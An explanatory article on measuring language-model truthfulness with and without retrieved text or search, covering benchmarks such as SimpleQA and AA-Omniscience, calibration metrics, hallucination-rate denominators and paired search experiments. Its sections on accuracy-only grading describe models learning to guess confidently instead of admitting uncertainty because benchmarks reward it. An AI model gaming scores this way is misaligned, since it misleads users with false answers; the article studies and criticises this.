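# Open-book and closed-book evaluation of language-model truthfulness

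## The two settings and the scores used in both

A language model's answers read equally well whether or not they are true, so researchers test truthfulness by asking a fixed list of questions and counting how many answers agree with reference answers. In a closed-book test, the model answers from what it learned in training, with no documents or search. In an open-book test, it answers using text that someone supplied or that it found itself at the time of the question. The same model can make different errors in the two settings, decline different questions, and express different confidence in its answers, so a truthfulness score means little unless the reader knows the setting.

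### One question in three forms

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions. One of the questions is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and the answer is Michio Sugeno.

In the closed-book form, the evaluator sends only the question. The model may give Sugeno's name, give a plausible wrong one, such as John Hopfield, who received the award a year earlier, or reply that it does not know. The test measures parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its trained weights alone. It is fair only if the fact could have been in the model's training data. For Google's FACTS test suite, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (*The FACTS Leaderboard*, 2025) therefore keep only closed-book questions whose answers Wikipedia supports, because they assume every large model has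 trained on Wikipedia. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revision of the SimpleQA set, is also meant for models running without tools.

In the first open-book form, the evaluator supplies one or more passages (the retrieved context) before the question, such as a list of the award's recipients by year. The model has to find the right row, and if it is off by one, it answers Hopfield again. How the evaluator selects the passages matters a good deal, as does whether the instructions confine the model to them. A person may have picked a passage because it contains the answer, or a retrieval program may have picked the wrong page. The grounding part of FACTS requires the model to use only the supplied document, which can run to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

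In the second open-book form, search, the model receives a description of a search tool and can write a query. A program runs the query and appends the results to the model's context, and the model then either searches again or answers. Cheng and colleagues give every model the same search engine because performance depends heavily on the engine. The evaluator still has less control than with supplied documents, since each model writes its own queries and so reads different pages. Unless the set-up forces a search, a model can also answer the Rosenblatt question without calling the tool, in which case its answer is closed-book even though the test is open-book.

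### Where the two settings come from

Open-book systems came first. Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, built a system called DrQA that answered questions from the five million articles of English Wikipedia. One component selected five articles by comparing their words and word pairs with those of the question. A neural network then scored the possible start and end points of an answer in those articles and returned the best short span. Because DrQA could only copy text and could not answer without an article, researchers had little reason to test what information it had stored.

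In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) tested how well a model could answer questions without consulting articles. They took T5, a Google model trained to fill in gaps in text, and trained it further on questions and answers, leaving out the documents that came with each question. They called the task "closed-book question answering", by analogy with an exam for which students must memorise everything beforehand. Systems like DrQA are open-book because they consult articles when answering. Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that an open-book system usually gives some indication of what it consulted, whereas T5 spreads its knowledge through its parameters and makes up realistic-looking answers when it is unsure.

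A few months later Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined the two designs. Their retriever searches an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each, and a generator reads the question together with a passage and writes an answer. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer is a weighted sum over the best few passages:

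$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) \approx \sum_{\text{passages}} p(\text{passage} \mid \text{question}) \times p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, passage})$$

Lewis and colleagues call the generator's weights the parametric memory and the index the non-parametric memory. Replacing the index updates the system's knowledge without new training. Unlike DrQA, which copies its answers from passages, their generator writes its answers, so it can give one that no passage contains. A model that is given text can still draw on its weights. If it is given the list of recipients and answers "Michio Sugeno", a reader cannot tell from the answer alone whether the name came from the list or from the weights.

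### Correct, wrong, abstained

A model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain, either by giving no answer or by saying that it does not know. The grader is now usually another language model that is given the reference answer, and it needs rules for unclear cases. Under the rules of Wei and colleagues, if the reference answer is Michio Sugeno, "Michio Sugeno, though I am not certain" is correct. "Possibly John Hopfield" is wrong despite the hedge, and "Sugeno and Hopfield" is wrong because part of it contradicts the reference. "Without researching the web, I cannot answer this question" counts as an abstention. Cheng and colleagues add a fourth label to their closed-book grading for cases in which the grader cannot tell whether the answer and the reference agree. Older tests compared strings of characters, which can mark a right answer wrong because it is phrased differently.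 *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that such a failed match does not by itself establish a hallucination, a term with several competing definitions.

Suppose a model is asked twenty questions, gets six right and four wrong, and abstains on ten. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 10/20 or 50%. Its wrong-answer rate, wrong answers over all questions, is 4/20 or 20%. Its attempted accuracy, correct answers over questions answered, is 6/10 or 60%. Its plain accuracy, correct answers over all questions, is 6/20 or 30%, the same as for a model that never abstained and got fourteen wrong.

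Abstention has its own category because scoring it as an error rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests award one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains.

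One remedy, which Wei and colleagues describe, is to subtract a penalty *p* for each wrong answer. An answer with probability *q* of being right then has an expected score of *q* − *p*(1 − *q*), which is positive only when *q* exceeds *p*/(1 + *p*). A model therefore gains by answering when it is more than 50% likely to be right under a penalty of 1, or more than 90% likely under a penalty of 9. The drawback is that someone has to choose the penalty. The same paper also uses an F-score, the harmonic mean of plain accuracy and attempted accuracy, which is 0.40 for the model above. The F-score needs no penalty, but it still encourages guessing. Wei and colleagues show that any guess with a better than even chance of being right raises the expected F-score, and their formula implies a lower threshold of half the current F-score. A model scoring 0.40 therefore gains by guessing whenever it is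 more than 20% likely to be right.

### Scoring confidence

Counting outcomes leaves out the model's confidence in each answer. Suppose each of the ten answers has a confidence between 0 and 1, which an evaluator can get by asking the model for it or by computing it from the model's token probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. For example, seven in ten of the answers given at 0.7 should be correct. Here are the ten answers with invented confidences.

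| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 3 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 3 × 0.16 + 1 × 0.36 = 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 2 × 0.09 = 0.18 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) took it over from earlier work and made it the main metric. For groups, or bins, *B*₁ to *B*ₘ and *N* answers in all,

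$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For the table, this gives 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.18, where 0 would be perfect. The formula drops the sign of each gap, so the score doesn't show that the model is overconfident at 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6. A reliability diagram does show this, because it plots accuracy against confidence for each bin.

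ECE also depends on where one draws the bins. Take only two, above and below 0.5. The first eight answers now share a bin, with an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.75, so their gap vanishes and ECE falls to 0.06. Not one answer has changed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, complain that researchers rarely justify their bins. A sensible precaution is to compute ECE twice, as *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) does, once with ten bins of equal width and once with bins that hold equal numbers of answers. (Ten answers are of course far too few for a real measurement.)

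The Brier score needs no bins. It goes back to weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up the problem of grading forecasts that come as probabilities. One takes the difference between each confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), squares it, and averages:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(\text{confidence}_i - \text{outcome}_i)^2$$

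The last column of the table adds up to 1.86, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.186, where lower is better. If an answer has probability *q* of being right and the model states *c*, the expected score is (*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Because the difference between *c* and *q* is squared, the expected score is lowest when the model states the true probability, *c* = *q*.

Discrimination, a separate property, is how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one correct and one wrong answer drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for perfect separation. The ten answers form 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. The correct answer has the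 higher confidence in 15 pairs and ties in 6. A tie counts as half a win, so AUROC is 18/24, or 0.75.

Suppose a second model gives the same ten answers but attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every one. Six of the ten are right, so it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. But its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, since Sugeno and Hopfield both get 0.6, and its AUROC is 0.5. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can push its ECE towards zero by always stating its average accuracy. The second model's Brier score is worse than the first's, at 0.240 compared with 0.186. The Brier score is the sum of a part for miscalibration and a part for the uncertainty that the confidence levels leave unresolved. These parts are 0.036 and 0.150 for the first model, and 0 and 0.240 for the second.

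A model can also separate its correct answers from its wrong ones perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it states 0.98 for its six correct answers and 0.92 for its four wrong ones, its AUROC is 1, yet anyone who trusts the 0.92 will believe four falsehoods. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, therefore reports ECE, the Brier score and AUROC together, and an evaluator comparing two settings would benefit from doing the same.

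Discrimination lets a system trade coverage for accuracy. If the first model withholds its two answers at 0.3, coverage falls from 50% to 40% of the twenty questions, while attempted accuracy rises from 60% to 75%. Withholding the answers at 0.6 as well lowers coverage to 20% without raising attempted accuracy, because accuracy is 75% at both remaining levels. The second model cannot make this trade because any threshold keeps all ten of its answers or none.

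### What retrieved text can change

Supplying text most obviously changes the knowledge available to the model. A list of recipients, for example, can fill a gap in the weights. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish uncertainty caused by missing knowledge, which better retrieval can reduce, from uncertainty in the question itself, which it cannot. If the Rosenblatt question omits the year, no document can settle which recipient the questioner meant.

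Supplying a text can also make a model more or less willing to answer. A model that abstains closed-book because it doesn't remember the name may answer once it has a page about the award, even if that page omits the year 2010. A model that remembers Sugeno may abstain open-book because its instructions confine it to a document that doesn't mention him. An abstention can therefore reflect a gap in either the model's memory or the text.

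Giving a model documents may change its expressed confidence as well as its accuracy, and the two may not change together. A page full of names and dates might raise the model's confidence whether or not the right name is among them. A model that is well calibrated closed-book may therefore be poorly calibrated when it has documents.

Finally, open-book tests give the grader more to check. In a closed-book test, the grader can only compare the answer with the reference. When documents are supplied, the grader can also check faithfulness, which is whether the answer agrees with the text. When the model can search, the grader can inspect its queries and the pages they returned. A faithful answer can still be false. If a misprint in the supplied list puts Hopfield in the row for 2010, "John Hopfield" is faithful but false, while "Michio Sugeno" is true but unfaithful.

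## Deciding what counts as a hallucination

Researchers use "hallucination" to mean either a false statement about the world or a statement that the supplied text does not support. An answer can contain one of these errors without the other, so anyone who reports a hallucination rate needs to specify which they counted. They also need to specify the denominator, because the choice of denominator can determine whether the rate rises or falls.

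### False answers and unsupported answers

If the evaluator puts a list of award recipients before the Rosenblatt question, four cases are possible, depending on the list and the answer.

| Case | Supplied list | Model's answer | Result against the reference answer | Result against the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and supported | Correct | Michio Sugeno | Correct | Pass |
| True but unsupported | Stops at 2009 | Michio Sugeno | Correct | Fail |
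| False but supported | Misprint for 2010 | John Hopfield | Wrong | Pass |
| False and unsupported | Correct | John Hopfield | Wrong | Fail |

When the list stops at 2009 and the model correctly answers "Michio Sugeno" from memory, the answer is good enough for someone who only wanted the name. But a reader who checks the list won't find the name there, and can't tell the answer from a lucky guess. With the misprinted list, the model follows its instructions perfectly but the reader ends up believing something false, which is the fault of whoever supplied the list.

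Tests that compare answers with a reference, such as SimpleQA, give the results in the fourth column, and tests of faithfulness, such as the grounding part of Google's FACTS suite, give those in the last column. Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal tasks, also tests faithfulness. Three judges check each piece of work against a list of criteria, according to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Work that contains a material hallucination, judged by the task's source documents, scores zero even if it meets every criterion.

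A test that supplies documents doesn't necessarily measure faithfulness to them. In GDP.pdf, which Artificial Analysis also runs, models answer questions about 4,592 pages of professional documents. The language model that judges the answers is given the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, but never the document. It can check whether a required figure is present, but it will probably miss an invented detail that no criterion mentions.

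Graders also differ in how much support they require. In MLCR-AA, a test on medical records, an answer has to be complete and contain no claim that contradicts the record. Suppose the record names a drug without its side effects, and the model adds them correctly from memory. The answer can pass in MLCR-AA because the addition doesn't contradict the record, but it would fail under the FACTS rule, which requires the model to keep to the document.

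The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination aren't much help here, because papers define them differently. Kalai and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt, and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or external reality. Their example of an intrinsic hallucination is DeepSeek-V3 answering 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", although the word was in the prompt. They take the distinction from earlier work, including *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, which used "extrinsic" for anything a summary adds to its source, whether true or false. A correct "Michio Sugeno" from memory would be an extrinsic hallucination under the older definition but not a hallucination under the newer one. The words "false" and "unsupported" are safer.

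How models rank depends on which errors are counted. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* (2026), a comparison by a company that offers access to many models, includes rankings from Vectara, which counts unsupported statements in summaries of supplied documents, and from the closed-book benchmark AA-Omniscience. Claude Opus 4.7 had a worse Vectara rate than GPT-5.5 (12.0% against 9.3%) but came second on AA-Omniscience, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are second-hand, and the models' makers have since replaced them, but they show why a claim that one model "hallucinates least" should specify the kind of error counted.

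An evaluator can measure truth in both the open-book and closed-book settings, but faithfulness only in the open-book one. Comparing a closed-book rate of false answers with an open-book rate of unsupported answers would mix the effect of the setting with the difference between the two kinds of error. The rest of this section therefore counts false answers as hallucinations.

### What to divide by

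Here are invented results for one model on the same 100 questions.

| | Closed-book | Open-book |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20 | 70 |
| Abstained | 60 | 15 |
| Wrong | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong-answer rate | 20/100 = 20% | 15/100 = 15% |
| Omniscience hallucination rate | 20/80 = 25% | 15/30 = 50% |
| Attempted accuracy | 20/40 = 50% | 70/85 = 82% |

When the model is given the text, its wrong-answer rate falls by a quarter, from 20 questions in a hundred to 15, while its Omniscience hallucination rate doubles. The wrong-answer rate covers all the questions, so it suits a user who wants to know how often the model will give a false answer. The Omniscience rate covers only the questions the model didn't get right, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Closed-book, there were 80 such questions and the model abstained on 60, for a rate of 25%. Open-book, there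 were only 30 and it abstained on 15, for a rate of 50%.

The two rates are related by

$$\text{Omniscience rate} = \frac{\text{wrong-answer rate}}{1 - \text{accuracy}}$$

so a gain in accuracy shrinks the denominator. Here it shrank from 80 to 30, much faster than the wrong answers fell. A user who wants to know how far to trust the answers that the model does give needs the attempted accuracy, which improved a lot.

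The totals behind the 50% don't show whether the text led the model to answer when it should have abstained. The text may have done no harm, with 45 abstentions and 5 wrong answers becoming correct and the other 15 wrong answers staying wrong. Or it may have corrected all 20 wrong answers and turned 30 abstentions into correct answers, but led the model into error on 15 questions where it had previously abstained. Both cases end with 70 correct answers, 15 abstentions and 15 wrong answers, so only comparing the runs question by question can distinguish them.

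A percentage labelled "hallucination rate" is close to useless without its denominator. Evaluators should publish the three counts for each setting so that readers can calculate any of these rates.

### AA-Omniscience

The Omniscience rate takes its name from the closed-book benchmark in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An automated agent running on GPT-5 drew the benchmark's 6,000 questions from authoritative sources. The questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics. One question is about the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. An answer of "28.0" is wrong and "25" is partly correct. If the model replies that it would need to check a table, that counts as an abstention.

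The model's instructions are to give only the answer, and to admit it if it doesn't know, since that is better than a wrong answer. Each correct answer then earns +1, each wrong one −1, and an abstention or a partly correct answer 0. The main score is the average, multiplied by 100:

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero. The invented model above would score 0 closed-book and 55 open-book. (The benchmark's own hallucination rate also has partly correct answers in the denominator, along with wrong answers and abstentions. The invented results contain none.)

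At launch, Jackson and colleagues found that only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly and scored about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, ranked higher, with a score of about −6. It answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it answered only about 22% incorrectly.

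Artificial Analysis has since updated the question set. For version 1.1, it dropped the questions that had become too easy and all 600 that it had published, and added new ones, for a total of 3,000. It warns that scores on the two versions are not comparable. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The order may not last, since OpenAI and Google both released more models in mid-November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

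The same leaderboard has different winners on its other two measures. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) carried a headline calling Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but Carbon leads only on the measure that combines accuracy and hallucination rate. A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, if it declines to answer nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to. On an older copy of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

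Carbon's score and hallucination rate imply that it got roughly 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. For Fable 5.1 the figures are 68% and about 22%. Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers count against it. If a wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, Carbon is well ahead. If it subtracts less than about half as much, Fable 5.1 is ahead.

The hallucination rate can also exaggerate a small change. On the original question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an accuracy of 67.2% for Fable 5.1 and 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5. The hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, but it covers only the third or so of the questions that each model failed to get right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose only from about 22.0% to 23.8%. This rise cancelled out the gain in correct answers, so the two models had the same score. Anthropic reports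 a similar change for another of its models, Mythos 5.1, which abstains less than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring has an odd consequence. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a later version could subtract only half a point for a wrong answer. That would change which guesses are worth making, which Kalai and colleagues argue evaluators should decide openly.

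### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination to both training and grading. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model cannot work out the ones it has barely seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthday questions wrong at that stage. They don't consider hallucination inevitable, because a program that answered only from a fixed table and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Later training could in principle teach a model to abstain, but they argue that grading discourages abstaining.

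Under accuracy-only grading, a wrong guess scores the same as an abstention. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, though under its scoring guide "I don't know" might still score lower than a passable answer containing a hallucination.

Their remedy uses the same kind of penalty as the one Wei and colleagues describe, under which answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds *p*/(1 + *p*). Kalai and colleagues choose a confidence threshold *t* first and set the penalty to match, at *p* = *t*/(1 − *t*). Since 1 + *p* is then 1/(1 − *t*), the break-even point is

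$$\frac{p}{1+p} = \frac{t/(1-t)}{1/(1-t)} = t$$

Answering only when confidence exceeds *t* therefore earns the most points. A threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a penalty of 3. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints a penalty of 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) By the same formula, AA-Omniscience implies a threshold of 0.5, and the half-point penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest would lower it to one-third.

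Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that penalties for wrong answers are not new, but they propose stating the confidence threshold and the penalty in the instructions. The AA-Omniscience prompt states that abstaining is better than a wrong answer but not by how much, so a model that abstains at 60% confidence loses points for what may be a reasonable reading of the prompt. When the prompt omits the threshold, whether a cautious or a bold model scores best depends on the penalty, whereas one model can be the best at every threshold if the prompt states it. An evaluator can also repeat the test at several thresholds to see whether the model answers fewer questions, and gets a larger share of them right, as *t* rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and they leave open whether current models have it.

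Telling a model to answer only if it knows may not be enough to prevent hallucinations. When asked for Adam Kalai's birthday with that instruction, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

In OpenAI's summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues illustrate the argument with two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA. The last two rows below are calculated from their figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
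|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Omniscience hallucination rate | 33% | 99% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of only 4%. The summary uses "rate of hallucination" for wrong answers as a share of all questions, so its figures of 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75% for o4-mini are not directly comparable with Artificial Analysis's rates.

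The comparison shows that models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates. It doesn't show that accuracy-only grading caused the difference, because the two models differ in many ways besides how their developers scored them. The mathematical part of the argument concerns what a model should do to maximise its score. How strongly developers train towards such scores is an empirical question, and the case that they do so strongly rests mostly on how much attention leaderboards get.

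### Guessing when search fails

Kalai and colleagues apply the same argument to models with search. They accept that retrieval reduces hallucinations, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published by *Nature*, lists retrieval as an effective remedy. But they point out that their proof covers any language model, with or without retrieval. When a search doesn't produce a confident answer, accuracy-only grading still rewards a guess. They deduce this from the scoring, and the 2025 paper doesn't test it by switching search on and off. They add that search may not help with errors such as miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", where no fact is missing.

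Suppose the model in the invented results above guesses on every question where it had abstained, with a 20% chance of being right each time. Closed-book, its 60 guesses add 12 correct answers and 48 wrong ones, raising accuracy from 20% to 32% and the wrong-answer rate from 20% to 68%. Open-book, it has only 15 abstentions to replace with guesses, so accuracy rises from 70% to 73% and the wrong-answer rate from 15% to 27%. The incentive to guess on each question is the same in both settings, but good retrieval leaves fewer questions to guess on. An evaluator who gives credit only for correct answers could therefore overstate closed-book knowledge more than open-book performance, and understate what the text contributed.

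### TruthfulQA and WebGPT

An older benchmark, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One asks what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, and a model that has learned the popular belief will mention arthritis. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience mostly catch models that lack an obscure fact rather than models that have learned a widespread error. The best model in TruthfulQA's original tests, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones.

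Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model could score 100% on truthfulness by answering every question with "I have no comment." They therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) reported an early open-book result on these questions in *WebGPT*. They trained GPT-3 to search the web, read pages in a text-only browser and quote from them. Their best model's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. The 21-point gap consists of answers that avoided falsehood but weren't informative. WebGPT did better than plain GPT-3, but it had also learned from human demonstrations and ratings, so the web pages don't account for all of the improvement. It still fell well short of people, partly because it sometimes quoted unreliable sources. In those cases, as with the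 misprinted award list, the retrieved text supports a false statement. A search is quite likely to find such text for questions built around popular errors.

TruthfulQA is now a poor choice for comparing the two settings. Its questions, with their accepted true and false answers, have been on the public web since 2021. A recent model may have seen them in training, in which case its closed-book score partly reflects memorized answers. A model with search may find the answers online. These effects may differ in size, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't remove them. Kalai and colleagues also note that post-training has reduced the repetition of common misconceptions. This makes a high score harder to interpret, because it may come from better knowledge, from training against this type of error, or from having seen the questions.

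Artificial Analysis limits the same risk by keeping most of its questions private. It can also check for leaks by comparing scores on the public and private questions. When version 1.1 came out, it did this for 86 models and found an average difference of only 0.2 points. If later models do much better on the public questions, leaked answers will be a likely explanation.

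## Testing the same model with search off and on

To find out how search affects a model's answers, an evaluator asks the model the same questions twice, once with search off and once with search on. The evaluator keeps the instructions, the grader and the model's other settings the same, then compares the two answers to each question, because the total scores may not show most of the changes.

Turning search on adds a description of the tool to the prompt, so the prompts for the two runs can't be identical. An instruction such as "search if you are unsure" makes no sense without the tool, and a model that can't follow it may abstain for that reason alone. It is safer to write rules on abstaining and answer format that fit both runs, and to change only the lines about the tool.

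### Which answers changed

Take again the invented model that got 20 of 100 questions right closed-book and 70 right open-book, and suppose that it found its text by searching. One way the individual answers could have changed is this:

| | Right with search on | Wrong with search on | Abstained with search on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right with search off | 15 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Wrong with search off | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
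| Abstained with search off | 43 | 5 | 12 | 60 |
| Total | 70 | 15 | 15 | 100 |

A model that always answered would fill only four of the nine inner cells (right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right, and wrong to wrong), because the other five are for questions on which the model abstains with search off, with search on, or both.

With search on, the model gained 55 right answers and lost 5, for a net rise of 50. The 5 it lost were a quarter of the answers it had got right from memory. Wrong answers fell only from 20 to 15, because search removed 14 but introduced 9. In 5 of those 9 cases, the model had said it didn't know when search was off.

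Search is still clearly worth having here. The 9 new errors are worth separating from the rest because the evaluator can open the pages the model retrieved for each one and find out whether they were wrong, whether they were about something else, or whether the model misread them.

Some answers would change even without search. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model with search off may answer "Michio Sugeno" in one run and "John Hopfield" in the next. The evaluator can measure this by running the search-off test twice. If 3 of the 20 right answers change in the second run, search probably caused only about 2 of the 5 losses that seemed to come from it. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper that also reviews SimpleQA, describes SimpleQA as having low variance between runs. But a total score can stay steady while some answers go from right to wrong and others from wrong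 to right.

The changed answers also determine how precise the comparison is. Suppose that, out of *N* questions, *b* become right and *c* stop being right. The difference in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*N*, and its standard error is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{\,b + c - (b-c)^2/N\,}}{N}$$

Using the same questions in both conditions helps detect small differences, such as those between two search engines. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions is 70% with one engine and 72% with another, because switching to the second corrects 50 answers and makes 30 correct ones wrong. The standard error of the difference is 0.9 percentage points, so the difference is a little more than twice its standard error. If the evaluator had given each engine a different 1,000 questions, the standard error would have been about 2.0 points, and a two-point difference could easily have been due to chance.

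### Obscure and popular subjects

One would expect search to help most on obscure subjects, because the model is less likely to have a correct answer that search could spoil. Mallen and colleagues tested this in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) with PopQA, a set of questions made from facts in the public database Wikidata. They calculated how popular each question's subject was. Retrieved text helped on obscure subjects, where the models did poorly from memory, but on some popular ones it misled models that would have answered correctly without it.

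The table above can explain how both results arise. Call the closed-book accuracy *a*. Let *r* be the share of the other questions that search puts right, and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,r - a\,s$$

In the example, *a* is 0.20, *r* is 55/80 or about 0.69, and *s* is 5/20 or 0.25, which gives the gain of 50 points. Search raises accuracy only when *a* is below *r*/(*r* + *s*), which is about 0.73 here. If the model answered 90% of questions about famous people correctly without search, and *r* and *s* stayed the same, search would lower its accuracy on those questions to about 74%.

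*r* and *s* won't stay the same in practice, since a search engine usually finds better pages for famous people too. Models and search tools have also improved a lot since 2022, so PopQA is a better guide to where spoiled answers occur than to how many there will be. An evaluator can fill in separate tables for popular and obscure subjects. If a set contains mostly obscure questions, as SimpleQA does, its average will overstate how much search helps users who ask about well-known things.

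Mallen and colleagues also studied whether a system does better if it decides for each question whether to retrieve anything. A current model with a search tool makes this decision itself, which complicates the comparison between search on and search off.

### OpenAI's results for GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results close to a paired test. They cover gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers; its smaller versions, mini and nano; and the faster gpt-5-main. For comparison, they also cover the older reasoning models o3 and o4-mini and the older fast model GPT-4o.

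The paired results come from long answers to two public sets of prompts. LongFact consists of requests for detailed answers about broad concepts or particular objects, such as people and places, and FActScore consists of requests for biographies. Another copy of o3 listed the claims in each answer and checked them on the web. The figures are the percentages of claims that were wrong, first with browsing off and then with it on.

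| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1 → 0.7 | 1.4 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9 → 0.6 | 1.8 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9 → 0.9 | 3.1 → 1.9 | 7.8 → 2.1 |
| o3 | 5.9 → 4.5 | 7.9 → 5.1 | 24.2 → 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 → 3.1 | 9.6 → 4.1 | 37.7 → 5.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8, no "on" figure | 1.3, no "on" figure | 6.9, no "on" figure |
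| GPT-4o | 0.9, no "on" figure | 1.1, no "on" figure | 5.6, no "on" figure |

These figures come from two bar charts and are matched to models by the order of the names in the legend. OpenAI writes that gpt-5-thinking makes over five times fewer errors than o3 on all three sets in both settings. If the first bars belong to gpt-5-thinking, only the figures in the o3 row fit that statement. No similar statement is available to check the bars for GPT-4o and gpt-5-main.

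Browsing made the biggest difference on the biographies, where it cut the share of wrong claims by about three-quarters for o3 and the three GPT-5 reasoning models, and by even more for o4-mini. This is consistent with the results on obscure subjects, since a biography contains many dates and places that a model may have seen only once or twice.

Browsing also changed the order of the models. In biographies, o4-mini made far more errors than o3 without browsing (37.7% against 24.2%) but slightly fewer with it (5.1% against 5.7%). Their order also reversed on LongFact objects. Anyone who used the closed-book results to choose between them for a product with search would have picked the wrong one, although the difference with browsing on is small and may be partly chance.

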